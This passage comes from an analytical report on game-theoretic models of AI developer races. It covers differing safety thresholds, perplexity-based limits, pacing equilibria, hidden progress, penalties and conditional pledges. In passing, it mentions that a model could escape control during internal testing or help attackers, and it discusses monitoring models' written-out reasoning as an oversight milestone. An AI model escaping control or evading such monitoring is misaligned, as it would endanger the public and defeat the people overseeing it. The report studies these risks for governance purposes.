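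In the model, the threshold changes from game to game, so information soon goes out of date. In reality, a discovery about where AI becomes dangerous might stay useful for years and help every developer, so the model could understate the value of such research. The model also overstates that value, because real developers can't buy certainty about the threshold.

In the model by Zhou and colleagues, adaptive players pay to learn the risk instead of the threshold. Suppose everyone in a group is adaptive, they all cooperate only if the risk exceeds the same tolerance t, and the group succeeds whenever they cooperate. If every level of risk is equally likely, the group's average chance of catastrophe is t²/2. This is 2% for a tolerance of 0.2, 12.5% for 0.5 and 32% for 0.8, compared with 50% if nobody ever cooperates.

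Ignoring the fee, such a group does best when t equals the cost of cooperating. If safety costs a tenth of the endowment, the group should act as soon as the risk passes 10%. This calculation assumes that all members read the same number and react to it at the same point, but AI developers use different tests and have set different limits.

### Different thresholds at different companies

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the limits in the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These are the points at which a company promises stronger safeguards or other measures. The differences are clearest for cyberattacks:

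- Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and the version of February 2026 dropped the category, although the company continued to test for it.
- Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the consequences. It applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale."
- OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do. "High" covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" covers one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

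Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has no equivalent at the other two companies. Because one company defines its threshold by abilities and the other by consequences, the same model could pass OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

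Such differences let a company adopt a weaker trigger and still claim to be as careful as its rivals. Outsiders often can't check the claim, because the tests are private. In game terms, the players don't agree on what counts as cooperating. The companies recognise that they depend on each other. Google DeepMind, for example, has written that its framework reduces risk effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

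As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company may exceed, and a shared way of measuring it. For cyberattacks, they would measure expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. They would adjust this for how the developer releases the model.

This would put the companies' thresholds into the same unit, but the figures are uncertain. One estimate puts the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe the other inputs, such as success rates and the effect of release conditions, as illustrative assumptions of their own. If AI increased a $500 billion total by just 0.2%, it would add $1 billion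 a year, the amount of damage above which laws in California and New York class a risk as catastrophic. (The laws count damage differently, so the comparison is only about scale.)

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. They found agreement easiest for automated AI research, for which they did not estimate harm. Their threshold there would apply when a model breaks the established trend in the rate of AI progress, and they argue that this already covers the wording of all three companies. It is easier to agree on because it avoids the question of how fast is too fast. If progress stayed on trend, developers could pass the true threshold without triggering this one.

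### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a single measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training, and lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that perplexity, together with other evaluations, was the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds.

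OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

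Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Altman and Brockman likewise want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

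Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the score. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress after pre-training, including the ability to reason step by step, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models get closer to it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

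The most serious problem for a safety limit may be that the score leaves out later training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Agreeing on such a limit now would also give developers a reason to put more effort into progress that the score does not measure.

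Comparing developers' models looks easier to solve. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested one of its own models on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies split text into tokens the same way, so their scores are directly comparable. For comparisons with other developers, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token, and using different test data. The data behind OpenAI's published scores came from its internal codebase, which it can't simply hand to every rival.

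An accurate perplexity score would show each developer how far the others had got. This would be useful because OpenAI says it has been making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But the score can't show where the danger begins. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity might therefore help the players see each other's contributions but leave them as uncertain as before about the threshold.

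### Agreeing on a line that may be wrong

Developers could agree on a line without knowing where the threshold lies. In a coordination game, players may settle on an option just because each expects the others to choose it. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. A round number such as 0.70 could be a focal point even if nothing in particular happened at that score. A single score would also be a clearer focal point than an estimate of expected harm, because developers could dispute each assumption behind the estimate.

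But a focal point helps only if players would stick to it when they expected others to do so. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could propose a common target before they paid, but this didn't prevent catastrophe in the groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, a total of 160 would have guaranteed safety and left each player with €32. Naming 160 as the target wouldn't have removed the incentive to contribute less. A player who withheld its six expensive chips would have saved €5.70 after the lost returns and added an expected loss of €4.50, for a gain of €1.20. If everyone had done the same, catastrophe would have been certain and each player would have finished with €20.

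A line can change these incentives if crossing it makes the others abandon their restraint too. The same player would then lose €12 to gain €1.20. The students couldn't react this way because they all paid at once, but a pause lasts for months, so developers could make their own restraint depend on their rivals'. They could use the line to decide when to react, provided they could verify that somebody had crossed it. This would work even if the line weren't the true threshold.

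An agreed limit must be close to the true threshold, or on the safe side of it, to prevent the catastrophe. A limit that is too lax may be worse than an open disagreement in one respect. The students who knew the threshold mostly paid just enough to reach it, and developers would probably go right up to an agreed limit as well. If that limit were too lax, they would all be in danger together, even though they had held back and perhaps while telling the public that they had kept to the safe level. If the limit is too strict, developers give up useful progress needlessly, and those who doubt the danger have a reason to leave the agreement.

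OpenAI proposes letting the limits change as safeguards improve. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One such detail is who decides that a safeguard is good enough. If developers decide, those closest to the limit have the strongest reason to say it should move.

The alternative is to build in a margin of safety, but this can increase the incentive to break the agreement, as the widest range in the experiment shows. If all players kept to an agreed total of 150, they would still suffer the catastrophe half the time and finish with €25 on average. At 200, they would be safe and finish with €30. But a player could gain €8 by withholding its expensive chips from a total of 200, compared with €4 from a total of 150.

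## Racing or pausing while safety work catches up

A limit that rises as safeguards improve, like the one OpenAI proposes, gives developers a long series of decisions instead of one. The simplest threshold game ends after a single choice, so it leaves out much of what happens in a race. Capabilities accumulate, so a developer that races this month is still ahead next month. Safety work advances too, so a system that would be reckless to build today may be acceptable in two years. Developers can also respond to each other before the race ends.

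*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed how the value of finishing first can lead AI developers to neglect safety, but each developer in its model decides only once. *To regulate or not* divides the race into rounds. Suppose that unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones and lose everything with probability p, and that the final prize far outweighs the earnings along the way. Developers as a group then do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so if developers copy those who do better, unsafe development spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, any p between about 33% and 78% makes safety better for the group, but unsafe development still spreads.

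### A threshold that rises

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (September 2026), also lets safety improve over time. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold, here the level of capability that current safety work can support, rises at a fixed speed g, also between zero and one.

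The risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it crosses the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time of a catastrophe that ends their profits, given that none has happened yet.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at rate r (in earlier sections, r stood for the risk of catastrophe).

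Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold and both firms are exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g and stay safe. Compared with racing, each firm gains 1 − g fewer units of capability per unit of time, which reduces its profit growth by α(1 − g). Its rival also gains less capability, which adds back β(1 − g). Both firms therefore prefer pacing when the hazard they avoid is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

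A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets nothing back, so it pays the full α(1 − g). These two costs divide the model's outcomes into three regimes:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but a pair of strategies in which both firms always race is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did.

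With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each course is worth to a firm, as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

| Hazard rate λ | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

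The units of time are arbitrary, and a discount rate of 3 means that a profit one unit of time away is worth 5% of the same profit today. The example therefore shows how the quantities are related, not how many months anything would take.

If the firms race at a hazard rate of 0.4, catastrophe is certain eventually and comes after 2.5 units of time on average. Both firms still prefer racing, because most of the profits they care about come earlier. Since both get the outcome they want, they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Everybody else bears a risk that the firms leave out of their calculation.

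When the firms can see each other's progress immediately, the model has no prisoner's dilemma, because pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms would be better off pacing. Each firm can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other stops, and this threat is credible between the cut-offs. A firm that starts racing gains no lead because its rival responds at once, whereas in the one-shot table at the beginning of this report, a developer could take business from a pacing rival before the rival could respond.

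Faster safety work makes pacing easier because it raises the speed at which firms can develop safely and reduces what they could gain by going faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cut-offs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a hazard rate of 0.9 is enough to make a leading firm slow down by itself. But if the hazard starts from zero at the threshold and rises steadily with the distance above it, racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard rises slowly enough, however close g comes to full speed.

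Even firms that cooperate may not choose the safe path. If a firm's own development raises its profits faster than discounting and the hazard reduce their value (r + λ < α), both firms can earn more by taking turns developing past the threshold than by pacing. That condition doesn't hold in the example, but where it does, an agreement can benefit both firms and still endanger the public.

### Slowing down alone

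As in the one-shot game, a firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down if an equally advanced rival always races. The rival advances the frontier anyway, so the slower firm only loses profits.

A leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which the leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead. If the leader paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both firms then race, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and slowing down is worth 0.340 to it, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.370 by the same formula.

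The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects to happen after it loses its lead. In this model, a rival that races to catch up does no harm as long as it stops at the leader's level. The lagging firm does race in the pacing equilibrium, which even makes the leader more willing to wait, because the wait is shorter.

A large lead makes waiting less attractive. At a constant hazard rate of 0.9, a leader on the threshold would wait for its rival only if it were less than about 0.29 units ahead. With a larger lead, it would do better to race and keep its advantage for as long as it survived. Closely matched developers may therefore find it easier to agree on a pace than a clear leader and its followers would.

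### Pausing after crossing the threshold

The calculation also changes if the firms are already above the threshold when they consider stopping, because they then have to pause completely until safety work catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard rate of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other would accept a pause of up to about 0.12 units of time, which is enough to make up for racing past the threshold for the same length of time. If they have raced past it for longer, both prefer to continue.

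Developers who wait for clearer signs of danger may thus find a pause less worthwhile than it would have been earlier. But this depends on whether existing systems are dangerous or only the building of new ones. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes only from building new systems. In its model, firms that stop building still earn from the technology they have and face no further risk, as if catastrophe struck when technology crossed an unknown threshold. If no catastrophe has happened yet, a late pause is then as effective against the remaining risk as an early one.

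Neither assumption fits AI completely. A model in use can escape control or help an attacker at any time, while training a stronger one creates new dangers that nobody yet understands. Gan includes both kinds of danger and assumes that each contributes half of the total when development runs at full speed. Slowing development then also adds danger, because the world spends more months with each dangerous generation of models. The delay reduces the total danger only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would increase the danger, and even a common rule should not require it.

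### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers do not see each other's progress immediately. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed delay, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. In the model, the rival learns of the capability only at deployment, which is also when profits and risk begin.

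Suppose both firms pace until they see evidence that the other has raced, and then race forever. A firm that secretly starts racing gains 1 − g units of capability on its rival per unit of time, so it builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. Once both are racing, the cheater keeps that lead until catastrophe occurs.

For a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and the other values as before, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

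B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns after the rival has started racing. If the rival noticed at once (L = 0), cheating would be worth 0.345, the same as an ordinary race. If it never noticed, cheating would be worth 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it survives only if B(L) is no higher than that. Solving B(L) = 0.4 gives

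L = ln(0.0718/0.0167)/2.4 ≈ 0.61.

The longest tolerable delay is therefore about 0.61 units of time, a little more than half the 1.1 units (1/0.9) that the firms would survive on average in a race. By then the cheater would be about 0.30 units ahead, and its profits would be roughly 36% higher than in a level race.

The longest delay that pacing can survive rises sharply with the danger, from 0.09 at a hazard rate of 0.6 to 0.35 at 0.8. At hazard rates of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is no longer worthwhile even in secret. Hidden progress brings back the prisoner's dilemma at intermediate levels of danger, where both firms would be better off pacing but each would cheat if it had enough time before the other noticed.

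Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. The paper suggests having evaluators work inside a company to track its unreleased models, and names METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, as a candidate. These evaluators would make cheating less profitable by shortening the delay, even without any power of enforcement.

The model probably overstates how attractive secret racing is, since it assumes an unreleased system is harmless. A system that escaped control during internal testing would end the cheater's profits before the cheater had earned anything from its lead. But the model also assumes that firms interpret their rival's record perfectly after the delay, whereas a real developer might mistake a sudden improvement for cheating. If firms respond to any apparent violation by racing forever, one false alarm would end the agreement. A milder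 response would make the agreement more likely to survive false alarms but would deter cheating less.

Visibility, too, solves only part of the problem. With any delay, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race from a level start, however high the hazard rate, because neither can lower the danger by slowing down if the other always races. *Racing to Ruin* shows that the outcome then depends heavily on trust, defined as each firm's belief that its rival is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium is certain to end in catastrophe. If it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until catastrophe. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Outside evaluators could confirm what a rival has done so far, but would find it harder to establish what it will do when it catches up.

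### How strong the incentive to race is

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows when firms can resist the temptation to race, but its example does not measure how strong that temptation is for real companies. Gan tries to measure it with a model in which three laboratories go through a takeoff period. The period begins with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It chooses a fixed share for capability research for the whole period, while safety research always gets 5%.

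If one of three laboratories takes a month longer, the delay reduces its expected payoff by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from discounting and 2.5% from its lower chance of winning the commercial prize. Because the laboratory is responsible for only a third of the industry's danger, slowing down alone removes a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing down together. The extra month is therefore worthwhile for it only if the same delay by all three would cut cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points, the figure given earlier for three laboratories.

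Under a common rule, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just 0.25 points. Such a rule would reflect the danger to everyone, and the prize would not affect the decision because one of the laboratories will win it in any case. A laboratory deciding alone would require a reduction 8 points larger, 0.5 points because it disregards most of the risk it adds for the others and 7.5 because it is competing for the prize.

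The table shows what happens if only one of these causes is removed. Gan's formula gives the 37 months in the second row.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
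| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% still allows substantial research by the end of the 69 months, because Gan assumes that the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. By then it has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than the 50% that a racing laboratory used at the start. Without that growth, such a small share would delay the technology far longer. If the common rule could delay it by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

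The contest between laboratories and their failure to count all the hazard they add reinforce each other, so the relative importance of each depends on which is removed first. The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points. If the laboratories already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest lowers it by only a further 27 points. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

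This result is less informative about real companies than its precision suggests. Nobody observed how much a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the disregarded hazard do not explain. The result also depends on the assumed 75% risk. With a 25% risk, the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of that smaller gap on average.

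Restraint by one laboratory achieves more here than against a rival that always races. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, because they have less to gain by hurrying when one competitor has nearly dropped out. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. However, if the prize is small enough relative to what laboratories earn without it, the others react to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

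In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to follow the common rule would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it. But the laboratories choose their research shares only once, so they cannot respond to a violation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the ability to respond sustains pacing. Gan's figures measure how much a laboratory gains by breaking the rule if nobody reacts, so they cannot show whether the threat of a reaction would stop it.

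### When safety research makes racing cheaper

The two models also differ on the effect of better safety research. It favours pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whereas in Gan's model it reduces the danger but also makes laboratories race faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories then raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which increases the probability to 66%.

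The results differ because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a safe level of capability and Gan's model doesn't. If there is a safe level, better safety research raises it and lets a cautious firm develop almost as quickly as a reckless one. If all research carries some danger, better safety research makes each step less dangerous, so laboratories have less reason to go slowly. In Gan's results, better safety research still improves safety overall, but by less than it would if the speed of development stayed the same.

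Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If each laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories would use all the rest for capability research, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would be about 54%, but adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. However, Gan's payoffs leave out revenue from customers during the takeoff period, so the model overstates how readily laboratories would stop serving them.

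Developers can also choose the speed of safety work, although *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats it as fixed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a single regulated laboratory that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, without slowing its capability research. If the laboratory does most of this extra safety work early and customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Early work is more valuable because it makes all later models safer. A laboratory in a race might not make this sacrifice, since its rivals would share the benefit, but a rule could require it without making any laboratory give up a lead.

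### How people behave in a race

These models assume that firms calculate the consequences of their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people actually respond to risk and to a rival. Its main regressions cover 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

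The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared it. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk in the 60% treatment.

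From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. The researchers had predicted that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%. *To regulate or not* predicts that, for players with the same speed advantage, unsafe development is dominant at 60% and almost absent at 90%. The comparison isn't exact, because that prediction is for races in which the final prize matters even more than it did in this experiment.

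The payoffs may explain this. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, which is the average length under the rules.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single unsafe move is enough to break a tie and win the whole prize. Even in the treatment with a 90% maximum risk, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The maximum risk therefore matters a lot to a player who always plays unsafe, but very little to one who only wants to get slightly ahead. If both players try to get slightly ahead, each has to make one more unsafe move than the other, and they can end up taking risks that neither wanted. A developer that cuts one corner to release its model a few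 weeks before a rival may be in a similar position.

If a participant's rival had just played unsafe, the odds that the participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, in a regression that controlled for the participant's own previous move and position. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how often they played unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the title, that people take more risks when they fall behind, is weaker. The effect appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.11). When the participant had just played unsafe, the estimate was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. The findings about position and the rival's moves are exploratory because the researchers looked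 for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. They caution that the estimates do not show cause and effect.

The risk in the experiment was also private, so a player who stayed safe could lose the race but could not be harmed by the other player's recklessness. In a shared catastrophe, caution would be worth less to a player who expected its rival to race. But each player would also have a reason to avoid provoking the other, whereas in the experiment the prize was the only such reason. The results cannot show which effect would be stronger.

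Participants' strong response to a rival's move matters for pacing because agreements like the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depend on retaliation. Participants played unsafe more than half of the time, even though they were apparently willing to retaliate and both players saw every move immediately after each round. They were strangers who could not talk to each other, and many began with an unsafe move, so there was often no pattern of safe play that the threat of retaliation could maintain.

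## Promises and penalties among developers

Retaliation can sustain a pacing agreement, but a developer that resumes racing to punish a cheat also puts itself in more danger. A fine, a lost contract or an order to stop training would penalize only the cheat.

Suppose that somebody catches a defector with probability d, and that the defector then loses a share f of its endowment. The expected penalty, df, gives a player a second reason to cooperate besides the chance of being pivotal. In the threshold game, cooperating now pays when

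rP + df > c,

where r is the probability of losing everything if the group misses its target, P is the probability of being pivotal and c is the cost of cooperating.

If c = 0.1, r = 0.5 and P = 0.1, cooperating costs 10% of the endowment, but the danger alone makes it worth only 5%. The expected penalty has to cover the remaining 5%, so with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 10% of the endowment.

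| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if r = 0.5 | Penalty needed if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | None is large enough |

The last column applies to a developer that does not believe in the danger. It also applies when all developers belong to one group and copy whoever earns most, because the shared loss then does not affect who earns most. If the penalty is large enough, developers do not need to agree about the risk.

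Existing penalties are far smaller than this. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.001% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public.

A penalty can help even if it covers only part of the cost. In the group of six that needs three cooperators, with c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, an expected penalty of 5% affects players' choices as much as halving the cost would. The tipping point falls from 20% to 12% cooperators, and the stable share rises from 63% to 74%. The chance of catastrophe at the stable share falls from 7% to 2.3%.

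False alarms weaken deterrence. If inspectors catch a defector 50% of the time but wrongly accuse a cooperator 10% of the time, defecting raises a developer's chance of being penalized by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty in the first example has to rise from 10% to 12.5%.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A developer can also reduce the risk of cooperating by promising to pause only if enough others do. Treaties often contain a similar rule, a minimum-participation clause, which says that the treaty binds nobody until a set number of parties have joined.

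The table shows what a developer gains or loses by committing itself in the same group of six. Each player starts with 100 and gives up 10 to cooperate. If fewer than three cooperate, the expected loss is 50.

| Other developers that commit | Unconditional pause | Pledge that takes effect with three members | Pledge that takes effect with six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +40 | +40 | 0 |
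| 3 or 4 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | −10 | −10 | +40 |

With an unconditional pause, a developer loses 10 if too few others join. A pledge that takes effect only if at least three developers join removes that loss, so there is no tipping point, and a developer does better by joining even when it thinks the others are unlikely to join. But each developer is still tempted to stay out and let three others pause. If the developers decide independently, each joins with about 64% probability, and the pledge fails to take effect about 13% of the time.

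Requiring all six developers to join also removes free-riding, since nobody can enjoy the benefits from outside, and no developer can lose by joining. But a single refusal cancels the whole pledge. Even if each developer is 95% likely to join, the chance that at least one refuses is 26%. A developer may also refuse because it doesn't believe the others will give up. If three cooperators are enough, the other five would do better to go ahead without the sixth, and the sixth knows it. The threat to give up is credible only in the weakest-link case, where five cooperators achieve nothing.

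According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic, the company's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same. The newsletter's author had dismissed it in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept."

Members of a conditional pledge also need reliable information about whether enough others are pausing. They have to choose the number at which the pledge takes effect without knowing how many developers need to pause for safety.

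### Penalties only for those who sign

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines a conditional pledge with penalties. It builds on the model in *To regulate or not*, in which unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in a setback. Before a race, two developers can now commit to developing safely throughout. The agreement holds only if both sign, and signing slightly lowers a developer's payoff in every round.

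Some players sign a promise to develop safely and keep it, while others sign to exploit a partner who slows down. Players can also decline to sign, whether or not they intend to develop safely. A player who signs and then develops unsafely can lose speed as a penalty, but one who never signed faces no penalty for developing unsafely. Han and colleagues describe the unsafe players who signed as dishonest and those who did not sign as honest.

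Either the betrayed partner or an institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, could punish a developer that breaks its promise. A partner that punishes also loses some speed. This creates a further free-rider problem, because a developer can keep its own promises and leave the punishing to others.

Punishing all unsafe development can do harm in this model. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and face a 20% chance of a setback, two of them together earn about 1.2 times as much from the prize per unit of time as two safe ones (1.5 × 0.8). A regulator that forced them to slow down would make both worse off. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Voluntary commitments don't require that knowledge, because developers sign when safety is worth the delay. Han and colleagues report that commitments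 with penalties produced socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short races they studied, and that a voluntary approach needs enforcement to be effective.

Letting developers stay out of the agreement is harmless in this model only because each developer's risk falls on itself. In a shared catastrophe, a developer that races without having promised not to also endangers everyone who signed. The model also measures social welfare by the developers' own earnings, so it can count a race as beneficial even if the race would put the public at risk. The result therefore supports penalties for broken promises more strongly than it supports letting frontier developers decline to make any.

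The main analysis also covers races between two developers. In the earlier model, the conditions under which safe development wins without intervention disappeared as the number of racers grew. A developer also cannot easily slow a rival. It could refuse to share safety methods or criticise the rival in public, but a supplier of chips or data centres could slow the rival much more.

### One enforcer or several

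In 2013, Vasconcelos and colleagues added punishers to the collective-risk dilemma. A punisher cooperates and also pays towards an institution that fines defectors. The institution operates only when it has enough backers. The researchers compared a separate institution for each group with a single one for the whole population. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the local institutions helped more groups reach their targets, even when the risk was low.

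A local institution can start with a few supporters in one group, while a global one needs support across the population. Groups with a working institution then do better, and players in other groups can copy them.

Sun and colleagues found the same advantage when institutions could also reward cooperators. In one example, a population of 100 played in groups of four that needed three cooperators, with a 20% risk and a cost of 10%. Groups reached the target 99.87% of the time when local institutions only gave rewards, and 56.6% when they only imposed fines. The players who pay for the institution share in the rewards but get nothing from a fine, so rewards attract more people to run it. However, the model doesn't limit the total budget for rewards, so it leaves open who would pay for them.

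These results depend on having many separate groups. If the frontier developers form a single group, a local institution that covers all of them is also the global one.

Having several enforcers could still help by catching more violations. If two independent bodies each catch half of all violations, together they catch 75%, and the penalty needed in the first example falls from 10% to 6.7%. A developer would also find it harder to mislead or win over both. Both benefits require the bodies to cover the same developers. If each state regulated only the companies in its own territory, a developer could move to the most lenient state.

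The market already gives developers some rewards for safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top," but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

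thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the bargain. Recruits may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, and if even the best current safety work is inadequate, copying it does not make up for a faster race. In the threshold game, such rewards lower c, but they don't tell anyone whether the group has reached its target.

### What developers have promised

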